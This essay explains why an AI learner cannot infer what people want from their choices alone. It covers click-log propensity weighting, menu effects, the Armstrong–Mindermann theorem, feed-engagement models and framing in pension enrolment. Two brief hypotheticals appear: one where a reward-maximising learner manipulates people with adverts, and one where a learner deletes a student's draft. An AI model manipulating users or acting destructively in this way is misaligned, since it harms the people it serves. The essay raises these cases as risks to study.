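Search engines and recommender systems can sometimes make this estimate, because they keep logs of what they displayed and where. Suppose a site displays items A and B 100 times each, with A at the top of the page and B further down. A gets 24 clicks and B gets 12, so A looks twice as popular. But people notice A 80 per cent of the time and B only 30 per cent. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, use a model in which people click an item only if they notice it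 and then judge it relevant:

Pr(click) = Pr(notice) × Pr(click if noticed)

Dividing the click rate by the chance of noticing gives

A: 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30

B: 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40

People who notice B are more likely to click it than people who notice A are to click A, so the order reverses. The method, called inverse propensity weighting, divides each click by the item's propensity, which here is the chance that a person notices it. That chance is 0.80 for A and 0.30 for B, so each click on A counts as 1/0.80, or 1.25 clicks, and each click on B as 1/0.30, or about 3.3. On average, the extra weight makes up for the clicks an item lost because people did not see it. The method does not need to determine whether a person who didn't click an item rejected it or overlooked it. When Joachims and colleagues tried the method on a working search engine, the search results improved substantially.

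The method needs good estimates of how often people notice each item. If people actually notice B more than 40 per cent of the time, A is the more appealing item after all. Joachims and colleagues estimated these rates in a small experiment that moved randomly chosen results to the top of the page. The rates must also depend only on information the system records, such as an item's position. Very low rates magnify errors, because a single accidental click on an item that people notice 1 per cent of the time counts as 100 clicks.

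*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) describes it as common to assume that an item's relevance does not depend on where it appears. The correction also assumes that people judge an item the same way wherever they see it. But some people may click the top result because they trust the ranking, much as some employees follow a default because they trust their employer. Dividing by the chance that people notice an item does not remove the effect of that trust.

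Many logs do not record what people saw. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) audited six months of logs from a news app. The logs included each reader's daily list of recommended articles, but not whether the list had appeared on the reader's screen. About 11 per cent of the clicks that Park could check were on articles in that day's list, compared with 9 per cent for a baseline drawn from the same day's recommendations. Readers also reached articles through headlines, search and notifications, so the list alone is poor evidence of what they were choosing between.

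Inverse propensity weighting also gives no information about options that the system never showed. Such an option has no clicks to weight, and its chance of being noticed is zero, so its weight would be 1/0. The log would look the same whether people would have loved the option or hated it. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call these gaps "blind spots" and prove that they can lead a system to choose badly even if it has unlimited data. In one of their illustrations, rewards run from −1 to 0, and the system may adopt a way of making recommendations that earns −0.7 when another would earn −0.1.

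Sachdeva and colleagues propose some partial remedies. A system can recommend only options it has shown before, limit how often it recommends others, or estimate the value of unseen options from similar ones. They found the second particularly effective. The first two limit the harm but reveal nothing about what people think of the unseen options, and the third is only as good as the assumed similarity. Likewise, if annotators compare only secular answers, no weighting of their choices will show that some of them would have preferred a religious one.

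### When the menu changes what an option means

Even a learner that knows exactly what a person noticed can go wrong if it assumes that an apple is the same option on every menu. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of one of his examples, a polite dinner guest would like an apple but doesn't take it because it is the last piece of fruit in the basket. She would have taken it if there had also been an orange. In another of Sen's examples, a person always takes the second-largest piece of cake. He takes the small piece when the choice is between small and medium, but the medium piece when there is also a large one.

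The guest's choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, because she picks nothing over the apple from one menu and the apple over nothing from another. They also violate a more basic condition, called property α or Chernoff's condition, under which removing an option a person did not choose should not change their choice. The guest did not choose the orange, yet removing it changes her choice. Her behavior is still rational, because she wants both to have an apple and to be polite, and she can do both only when there is other fruit in the basket.

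The standard choice model cannot represent this, because it assumes that the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two options depends only on the rewards of those options, not on what else is on the menu. Suppose the guest goes to many dinners, and the apple is the last piece of fruit at half of them. She takes it only at the other half. A learner that fits one reward to each option will infer that she is indifferent between an apple and nothing, although she would have liked the apple every time.

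The visitor who turns down tea when a friend also offers cocaine violates the same conditions, but does so because the offer reveals something about the friend. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) point out in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* that the visitor's wish to avoid the company of drug users makes sense without any mention of a menu, unlike the rule against taking the last piece of fruit.

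They also discuss an older restaurant example. A customer who can have steak or fish orders fish. The waiter then says that frog's legs and snails are available too, and the customer switches to steak. In the customer's experience, only good restaurants serve frog's legs, and steak is worth ordering only at a good restaurant.

A learner should make different predictions in these cases. The customer now knows the restaurant is good and will probably order steak next week even if frog's legs are off the menu. But the guest will decline the apple again the next time it is the last piece of fruit.

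Some philosophers reply that these examples describe the options badly. They say that taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of several pieces of fruit, and that the guest's choices are consistent once the options are described that way. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that redescribing the options can restore consistency, but argue that this does not answer Sen, because judging whether a consistency condition is reasonable still requires knowing the person's motives. A learner would have to know that the guest cares about manners before it could describe her options correctly. Treating every option as new whenever the menu changes would avoid this problem, but then no choices could violate the axioms, so testing for consistency would be pointless.

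Another reply is that the axioms were meant to apply only to menu changes that give the person no new information about the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* expresses doubt that anyone can distinguish these changes from others without relying on conditions of the same kind as the axioms.

Sometimes an extra option changes a choice without giving the person any good reason to change it. Suppose one phone plan offers 10 gigabytes of data for £10 and another offers 20 for £16. A seller who adds a decoy, a third plan with 18 gigabytes for £16, may persuade more people to buy the second. The decoy is plainly worse than the second plan but not plainly worse than the first, so it makes the second look good. A related pattern is the compromise effect, in which people favour a middle option, such as a medium-priced bottle of wine. This may be sensible for a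 buyer who knows little about wine and uses the range of prices as a guide.

A customer who switches plans because of a decoy violates the weak axiom, as the polite guest does. But the guest's reasons explain both of her choices, whereas the customer's choices give a learner little idea which one the customer would prefer after comparing the plans carefully.

Some apparent menu effects arise even though no individual's choice depends on the menu. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) gives an example about pets, illustrated here with a population of 1,600. There are 400 cat people, who choose a dog a quarter of the time, and 1,200 dog people, who choose one three quarters of the time. Nobody ever chooses a fish. Suppose 300 people of each type see a menu with only a cat and a dog, and 300 of these 600 choose a dog. The other 100 cat people and 900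 dog people see a menu that also includes a fish, and 700 of these 1,000 choose a dog. Adding the fish seems to raise the share of people choosing a dog from 50 to 70 per cent. If everyone had seen the same menu, 62.5 per cent would have chosen a dog, with or without the fish.

This can happen whenever a menu depends on who is choosing, as it does in any personalised feed. Researchers have often studied menu effects using surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops. But the data counted walking as an option only for people who lived within four miles of their destination, and driving only for people with a licence and a car in the household. When Tomlinson and colleagues controlled for differences between the travellers, the menu effects were no longer statistically significant.

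Tomlinson and colleagues also studied hotel bookings on Expedia, where the search results probably reflect what each traveller is looking for. If all the hotels on the page suit a traveller, the cheapest is an obvious choice, and a model trained on the bookings will overestimate how much the traveller cares about price. They applied inverse propensity weighting to whole menus, giving more weight to bookings from menus that such a traveller was unlikely to see. This greatly reduced the estimated importance of price. Some menu effects remained and may be real.

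The correction depends on information about the travellers, such as how many children they had with them. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that if menus depend on who is choosing, people with stable preferences can produce any pattern of choices. A learner given only the menus and the choices therefore cannot determine whether having a fish on the menu made people want a dog or whether people who already preferred dogs were more likely to be offered the fish.

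## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

The third premise is that the learner has the right choice model, which is its assumption about how preferences and errors produce choices. Suppose a learner knows how a company presented its pension plan and which options an employee noticed. It still has to judge how well her choices serve what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that her behaviour alone cannot determine this, even if the learner knows what she would do in every possible situation.

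### Any reward fits any behaviour

The proof divides a person into two parts. A reward function R scores each action she could take in each situation. A planner p, which is another name for a choice model, turns R into a policy π, a complete list of what she does in each situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if

p(R) = π

The learner observes her behaviour, π, and tries to infer her reward function, R. But for every reward function, there is a planner that produces exactly π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Similarly, if you know only that the product of two numbers is 12, the first could be any number except zero, because a suitable second number always exists.

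Three different accounts could explain why an employee has kept her default place in the pension plan for five years. In the first, being in the plan is worth 1 to her, being out is worth 0, and her planner (the process that turns her values into choices) picks whichever is worth more, so she wants the plan and chooses well. In the second, being in is worth −1, being out is worth 0, and her planner never sends in a form, whatever is at stake, so she wants the cash but doesn't act to get it. In the third, both are worth 0, and her planner keeps the default when switching would gain her nothing.

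Seeing her choose under the other default would not show whether she is doing what she wants or making a mistake. Suppose she again does nothing, and so stays out. This rules out the explanation that she always values being in at 1 and always picks the better option. But the value of being in can depend on the situation. If she likes to go along with whatever her company has arranged, being in is worth 1 when the company has enrolled her and −1 when it has not, and she has chosen well both times. This is plausible, because some employees do take defaults as advice. Inertia explains both choices equally well, and records from a hundred more companies would leave the learner with the same two explanations.

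Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Adding a constant to every reward does not change how options rank. If someone's choices fit several reward functions because they faced too few situations, a learner can narrow these down by observing more situations, provided the person chooses optimally. Neither point helps a learner separate wants from mistakes when it does not know how well the person chooses.

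Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how much harm the ambiguity could do. They measure harm by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the person's reward function. A theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for corrupted reward signals also applies here. It shows that whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

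In the pension case, suppose the machine must either put the employee in the plan or keep her out, and each outcome is worth between −1 and 1 to her. The largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when she gets an outcome worth −1 and the other was worth 1. If the machine enrols her with probability x, its worst-case expected regret is the larger of 2x and 2(1 − x). This is smallest at x = 0.5, where it equals 1, half the maximum. A machine that has watched her for five years therefore can't guarantee lower expected regret than one that tosses a coin. This bound concerns the worst case, so it does not show that a machine would do this badly with a typical person. But to expect better, the machine has to assume something about her that it did not observe.

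### Why simple explanations do not help

Many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple ones. The same rule, Occam's razor, might seem to rule out an employee whose planner ignores everything she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They find that some of the simplest explanations are useless. Three of them, which they call degenerate, are these:

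| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Does what she does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| (p_g, R_π) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is a mistake |

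The degenerate pairs are close to the simplest compatible pairs possible. Running a compatible planner on its reward function recovers the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs add only a few lines of code to the policy.

A sensible explanation probably needs much more information. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong the effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and who is most susceptible. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that most of this information is not in the policy, because it depends on judgements about which behaviour counts as a bias. This part of their case is a conjecture, which they support partly by noting that nobody has yet found a simple rule for inferring wants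 from behaviour.

They do prove that simplicity cannot separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair (−p, −R) fits the behaviour exactly as well as (p, R) and is about as simple, since it only adds two minus signs. Suppose the sensible account is that the employee wants a comfortable old age and pursues it fairly well, except that she puts off paperwork. In the reversed account, she wants to be poor in old age and is very bad at achieving it. A machine that accepted one of the degenerate pairs would mostly have nothing useful to do for her, but one that accepted the reversed pair would work to make her poor.

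The proofs depend on the programming language used to measure length. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program, but designing it would require already knowing which pair is sensible. Simplicity still fails to identify the sensible pair if running time is counted as well as length.

Preferring simple explanations works well in physics, where scientists also split what they observe into laws and starting conditions. It would work better for people if human behaviour came from a goal and a procedure for pursuing it, because the shortest program for the behaviour might then contain both. But a program with both reversed would still be nearly as short. There may also be no such goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any reward function can represent human preferences, partly because people have values they cannot compare with one another, and partly because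 they construct some preferences as they go.

Examining how a person reasons might reveal more about what she wants than watching her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats nearly anything Bob could hold, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have worked out from his confidence that he must hold the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could tell from her code whether she reasons from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided that a variable called "cards" actually represents the cards. For a human Alice, we would first have to find out what her brain activity represents.

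The ambiguity matters especially when the learner can influence the person. Suppose a learner shows people manipulative adverts and they then buy the product. Their behaviour is consistent with now wanting the product and buying it rationally, but also with wanting what they always wanted and having their judgement overridden by the advert. Even a small probability on the first explanation can lead a learner that maximises expected reward to manipulate people. Say honest service is worth 10 to someone, while manipulated behaviour is worth 8 by her original reward function and 1,000 by the new one, because the new want is so easy to satisfy. If the learner gives the new reward function a 1 per cent chance of being right, the expected reward from manipulating her is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 8, or about 18, compared with 10 from honest service.

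### Who decides what counts as a mistake

People often agree about each other's mistakes. If a colleague complains about her pension deductions every month and keeps losing the form, nearly everyone would conclude that she wants to leave the plan. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these normative assumptions did not come from observation alone. A machine could use the same assumptions.

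That is a good practical reply, but people can agree on assumptions that are wrong, and they don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

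Accurate prediction cannot justify a normative assumption, because every compatible pair of wants and mistakes predicts the same behaviour. For some mistakes, the facts are nearly enough to justify it. If an employee picks a fund because she misread a 2 per cent fee as 0.2 per cent, her choice is an error unless her aims are very odd. But facts about pensions don't determine how much next year should count compared with today. An economist who calls her procrastination a mistake is siding with her long-term plans over her wish for a free afternoon. The economist may well be right, but needs a reason other than the employee's behaviour.

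The obvious source for a normative assumption is the person's own opinion. The blog post *Normative assumptions* considers assuming that people's stated regrets are accurate, then extends the idea to other things people say about themselves. But stated regrets have the same weaknesses as other stated preferences, since people are not always honest and their answers can depend on how they are asked. Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose the same option under every frame prefer that option. This assumption is also normative, though it is easier to accept than most.

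### Long sessions and satisfied users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a model of online feeds to show how much can depend on such an assumption. It compares a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more or may be hoping that the host will put it out of reach, and the host sees an empty bowl either way. In the model, the platform wants to please its users, so any harm comes from misreading them rather than from pursuing advertising revenue.

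The model gives each user two decision-makers. System 2 is thoughtful and looks ahead. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. System 1 is impulsive. With probability p, an item appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. While system 2 is interested, an item is worth v on average. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. The averages for a session are

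Items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The two terms correspond to two phases. The first covers the items system 2 wants and always includes at least one. The second covers the items the user watches only because system 1 is hooked, and it may be empty, because the user can leave at once if the last wanted item did not appeal to system 1.

Let v = 2 and W = 1. With q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the user watches five wanted items on average and gains 1 from each, then watches one unwanted item and loses 1. The platform can lengthen the session in two ways:

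| Feed | q | p | Average items | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |

Both changes raise the average session from six items to nine, but one makes the user worse off and the other better off. A platform that treats longer sessions as a sign of satisfaction will count both as equal improvements.

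If the platform trusted the model, it could tell these two feeds apart by examining every session length and not just the average, because the lengths vary more in the second feed. But no number of recorded session lengths could distinguish feeds that differ only in having the values of p and q swapped, because their session lengths have exactly the same distribution. For example, if each item were worth 4, a user with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 would gain 14 on average, while one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 would gain 2.

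Kleinberg and colleagues also use the model to explain why heavy users sometimes quit abruptly. The user's System 2 decides whether to open the app, and does so only if the expected gain is positive. Sessions get longer as the platform raises p from its level in the original feed, but once p exceeds 5/6 the user stops visiting. A platform that maximised session length would therefore set p to 5/6, where she watches ten items and gains nothing.

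Other data would help, such as users' ratings of how worthwhile each session was. In the model, users of the feed that is harder to put down would report an average of 1 after a nine-item session, the same as after a single item. Users of the more interesting feed would report about 6.5 after nine items. The platform could also insert suggested breaks. If many users leave as soon as they reach one, system 1 was probably keeping them on the feed. These methods rely on further assumptions, such as that users answer accurately and that a break returns control to system 2. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the data alone cannot establish how a design feature affects users' behaviour.

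The model's central normative assumption is that system 2's preferences are the user's actual preferences. Items also have value for system 1, but the model leaves that value out of the user's utility. Someone who thinks an hour of silly videos is good for a tired nurse, even if she feels she should have done something else, could include that value and reach the opposite verdict on the same session. Philosophers also dispute whether people have an inner rational self of this kind. The model shows that engagement can mislead a platform if system 2's preferences are the right standard, but it doesn't justify using that standard.

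### Building mistakes into the choice model

Researchers were trying to give learning algorithms better models of how people choose well before the current generation of AI. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) replaced random error in the model with particular mistakes, including false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses value quickly over the first short delay and more slowly after that. In the simplest version, a reward of u after a delay of d is worth u/(1 + d) now.

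Suppose a woman values a meal at a vegetarian café at 10 and a doughnut at 6, and she discounts each by dividing its value by one plus the minutes she must wait for it. The café is five minutes away, and her route passes a doughnut shop after three minutes. When she sets out, the café meal is worth about 1.7 to her and the doughnut 1.5, so she heads for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café meal, still two minutes away, only about 3.3, so she buys the doughnut. A person who foresees this may take a longer route that avoids the shop.

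In one test, Evans and colleagues gave their program three trips by the same person, who ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour. A model that allowed only for random error implied that she preferred doughnuts. Their program, which allowed for temptation, put the probability that she preferred the café at 59 per cent. When the researchers showed the trips to 50 people, 54 per cent (plus or minus 7 points) thought she preferred the café, which is close to an even split.

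The program treats discounting as a bias, so it defines what the walker really wants as what she would choose if delays did not matter. The researchers also used human judgement as the standard for a good inference, though they hoped later work would find an alternative. Her detour is good evidence that she wanted to avoid something, but in a related test, a noodle shop on the longer route was closed, and some people thought the walker simply had not known that.

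Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that explains all behaviour by a preference for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

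They therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated people with various biases moving around small grids, and trained a neural network to imitate how those people turned rewards into actions. They then used the network to infer rewards, and measured how much of the available reward a machine would collect by pursuing the inferred reward. Averaged over all the simulated people, the machine collected 67 per cent when the network was trained on perfect planners, 80 per cent when it was trained on Boltzmann choosers, and 86 and 90 per cent with the two main methods that learned the planner.

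One of these methods started with a network that imitated a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. Its normative assumption is that people come close to getting what they want. When Shah and colleagues removed that starting point, the share of reward collected fell to 2.6 per cent, yet the network became better at predicting behaviour. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, it predicted 72 per cent of actions in new grids, up from 64 per cent. As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest, the network found an accurate account of people's actions that was almost useless for identifying what they wanted.

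The other method learned a person's biases from tasks in which the researchers already knew what the person wanted, then applied them to other tasks. It doesn't assume that people are nearly rational, but somebody has to supply the known wants, and people must plan the same way in both kinds of task. Shah and colleagues call the second requirement a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different areas of life. The networks were also imprecise planners. For the perfect planner, an exact model collected 98 per cent of the reward, compared with 86 to 89 per cent for the methods that learned the planner.

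If a learner does know someone's bias, that person's mistakes can help reveal what they want. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour does not show which one she would rather have. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers choices between two actions when the facts are unclear. A doctor who is certain of the diagnosis will treat the sick and send the healthy home whichever error she considers worse, but her decisions in borderline cases do reveal her view. The paper proves that with enough uncertain decisions a learner can identify exactly how a person weighs the two errors, even if the person decides imperfectly, but only if the imperfections meet certain conditions.

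More recent work applies the idea to chat assistants. As an example of a bias in people's labels, Horter and colleagues use the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first. Instead of holding β, the rationality parameter, fixed, Horter and colleagues give each label its own value:

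β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is the probability, as estimated by a language model acting as judge, that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a bias. θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a label with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, while one with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.02, so the learner learns almost nothing from it.

Horter and colleagues tested this on a large set of questions designed to provoke biases, using simulated labels, three quarters of which favoured the biased answer. A model trained with a fixed β answered correctly about 2 per cent of the time. When β varied by label, the model answered correctly 67.6 per cent of the time, up from 42.4 per cent before this training. The method worked only where the judge could recognise the bias. Compared with the fixed-β model, correct answers rose by over 80 percentage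 points for 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types on which the judge did little better than chance.

Here the answer key supplies the normative assumption. The researchers count a label as a mistake if it disagrees with the key, and they used a small set of labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge. Probability theory supports the key for the Linda problem, but nobody has a key showing whether an employee should prefer a pension to cash. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say, and reply that they overrule people only where long-running psychological experiments have shown them to be less rational. This defence is reasonable for errors of logic. It is weaker for choices about time or risk, because experiments can show that people are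 inconsistent without showing which of their choices is the mistake.

All these methods try to extract more information from choices people have already made. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether a system could identify a bias by changing what happens to the user. Their simulated user repeatedly picks from several options, each of which succeeds or fails at a fixed rate, and learns from the results. A biased user misperceives some results, and the system can observe only the user's choices.

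Suppose restaurant A serves a good meal 80 per cent of the time and restaurant B 50 per cent, and a diner remembers half of all bad meals as good. The rates will seem to her to be 90 and 75 per cent, and she will choose exactly as an accurate diner would in a town where those were the true rates. Biechy and colleagues prove that in cases like this no method that uses only choices can do better than guessing whether a person is biased, however much data it has. The diner still thinks A is better, so a learner that needs only the ranking will get it right, though it will underestimate the gap.

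Confirmation bias is more damaging because the distortion grows with the user's confidence. Someone who is sure that B is excellent dismisses nearly every bad meal there, which makes her even more confident. Biechy and colleagues prove that, with certain starting beliefs, such a user may keep choosing a worse option forever. In one simulation, the biased user had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased one after 1,000 choices.

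Confirmation bias can be detected because it depends on the user's confidence. If the system makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias sticks with it. In simulations, the two became almost completely distinguishable after 16 rounds when the system forced the user to keep choosing the option, and after 27 when it intervened only on choices the user made freely. The same test can fail for a distortion that does not depend on confidence. For example, a diner who overlooks half of her good meals but always notices the bad ones reacts to forced failures just as an accurate diner would. It is still unknown whether a system could detect confirmation bias merely by watching.

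Biechy and colleagues do not propose using this method on real people as it stands. Sixteen failures in a row would drive most users away, and the researchers argue for a strict ban on faking outcomes. Identifying a bias also does not show how to help the person who has it. The method assumes that the system knows roughly what form the bias might take, and that the user wants objective success rather than the success she perceives. The second assumption is easy to accept for a patient choosing between medicines, but harder for the diner, who may enjoy her evenings at B because she is convinced that the food is good.

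## Recovering preferences by varying how options are presented

A learner can often find out more by offering people the same options under different frames and comparing their choices than by running a more extreme experiment, such as faking sixteen bad meals in a row, which might expose a diner's bias. If an employee joins the pension plan whether or not her company enrols her automatically, that is good evidence that she wants to be in it. But most records contain each person's choice under only one frame, so a learner can't tell from them which employees would join either way.

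### Rankings that no frame reverses

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose ranking option x above option y for a person only if she never chooses y when x is available, under any of the frames studied. This rule ranks sharing above privacy for a customer who shares her data under both the opt-in and the opt-out form, but leaves the two unranked for a customer who follows the default, because she has chosen each option over the other once.

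This rule never overrules a choice. If a person picks an option from a menu under some frame, nothing else on that menu can rank above it. The rankings also never form a cycle, which would leave an adviser with no best option to recommend. Suppose someone picks a over b, b over c and c over a, but picks a when all three are on offer. The rule ranks a above b and b above c, but leaves a and c unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs than theirs.

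The drawback is that the rule often gives no answer. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a shopper takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. She may like the jam and find the big display overwhelming, or she may not much want jam. Because her choices conflict, the rule does not rank strawberry jam against nothing. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the rankings can be "extremely coarse" when choices conflict badly. The rule gives no ranking for a quarter of the privacy customers, who are the only ones whose data the default affects.

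Bernheim and Rangel argue that a person can't settle a conflict between her choices by choosing which of them to trust, because that would be one more choice, made at a particular time and under a particular frame. For example, someone who decides on Monday to stick to her plan when she is tempted on Friday is making that decision while the temptation is still days away.

They prefer to discard choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. Suppose a man chooses x after hearing the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark for him to read, his choice of x is the better guide to his preferences. Similarly, American visitors to Britain may step in front of a car because they looked left for traffic that was coming from the right, so stepping out doesn't reveal a preference for being hit. Discarding such choices relies on normative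 assumptions that almost anyone would accept. It is much less obvious which choice to discard when a customer fully understands two forms with different defaults and follows the default on each.

### What consistent choosers prefer

Goldin and Reck get further by assuming more. They need four assumptions:

1. The frame does not change which option anyone prefers.
2. Which frame people see is unrelated to what they would choose under either one.
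3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
4. If the frame affects people's choices, it pushes all of them the same way.

Let Y(1) be the share of people who choose an option when the frame favours it, and Y(0) the share who choose it when the frame favours the alternative. Under the fourth assumption, only consistent choosers ever choose against the frame. Y(0) is therefore the share of the population who would choose the option under both frames, and 1 − Y(1) is the share who would refuse it under both. This gives

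Share who choose consistently = Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)

Share of these who prefer the option = Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1))

In the privacy example these shares are 40 and 35 per cent, so 75 per cent choose consistently. Of these, 0.40/0.75, or about 53 per cent, prefer sharing. The calculation needs only one choice from each person and does not identify which people are consistent.

Averaging the two forms gives nearly the same figure, 52.5 per cent, but only because the consistent customers are almost evenly split. When half the customers see each form, half of those who follow the default end up sharing, whatever they want. The average therefore mixes the consistent customers' 53 per cent with this 50 per cent, which pulls it towards one half. Goldin and Reck point out that this could change the result of a referendum that needs a large majority. Suppose a proposal needs two thirds of the vote, 60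 per cent of voters are unaffected by its wording, and 70 per cent of these support it. If officials print two opposite wordings on equal numbers of ballots, the proposal gets 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50, or 62 per cent, and fails.

The gap is larger in Goldin and Reck's real data, which come from the company that Madrian and Shea studied. They compare 4,185 employees hired in the year before automatic enrolment with 5,702 hired in the year after. Under opt-in, 49.1 per cent enrolled. Under automatic enrolment, 85.9 per cent did and 14.1 per cent opted out. Adding the 49.1 per cent who enrolled under opt-in to the 14.1 per cent who opted out under automatic enrolment gives 63.2 per cent who choose consistently, and 77.7 per cent of these prefer to be enrolled. The average of the two enrolment rates is only 67.5 per cent. In the standard choice model with β = 1, a learner would estimate the reward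 for enrolment as 0.73 using the average and 1.25 using the consistent employees.

### From consistent employees to everyone

Goldin stresses that an employer choosing a default needs to know about the employees whose choices depend on the frame, because the consistent employees will end up with what they want whatever the default is. Some philosophers and psychologists, however, think that people whose choices depend on the frame have no preference worth recovering.

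The data alone cannot reveal what the other 36.8 per cent prefer. Each estimate below adds an assumption about these followers to the original four.

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Followers who prefer enrolment | All employees who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 49.1 to 85.9% |
| They are no keener on enrolment than consistent employees | 0 to 77.7% | 49.1 to 77.7% |
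| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They follow the default because they have little at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The third row is hard to believe because people who resist a default also seem more likely to want a pension. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among employees who chose consistently, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. This pattern is the reason for the upper limit in the second row.

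The fourth row corrects for it by matching followers with similar employees who choose consistently. Goldin has an invented example that shows how much this can matter. At a firm where 60 per cent of employees are graduates, the enrolment rates are:

| | Opt-in | Automatic enrolment | Consistent | Consistent employees who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 56% | 66% | 90% | 62% |
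| Non-graduates | 16% | 76% | 40% | 40% |
| Everyone | 40% | 70% | 70% | 57% |

Most followers are non-graduates, because few graduates follow the default. Of the 30 followers in every 100 employees, 0.6 × 10 = 6 are graduates and 24 are non-graduates. If followers want what consistent employees with the same education want, only (6 × 62 + 24 × 40)/30, or about 44 per cent, prefer enrolment. Opting in or out reveals only the preferences of consistent employees. Because fewer people opt out of automatic enrolment (30 per cent) than opt in under the older rule (40 per cent), an employer who relied on these counts would wrongly infer that most followers prefer enrolment.

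Matching fails if followers differ from similar colleagues in some way that the employer cannot see. The last row of the pension table takes an extreme case, in which they differ in how much they care. If the cost of switching is all that keeps people at the default, the followers are those who nearly don't mind either way, and they should be more evenly divided than people with strong views. Goldin and Reck fit this model group by group, but a version for the whole firm takes three lines. Assume that the value of enrolment follows a bell curve across employees, with mean m and switching cost c, both measured in standard deviations. The 14.1 per cent who opt out value enrolment below −c, and the 49.1 per cent who opt in value it above c. Reading these shares off a table of the normal curve gives

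−c − m = −1.08 and c − m = 0.02

so m ≈ 0.53 and c ≈ 0.55. The share of employees who value enrolment above zero is then about 70 per cent, close to the published 69.2.

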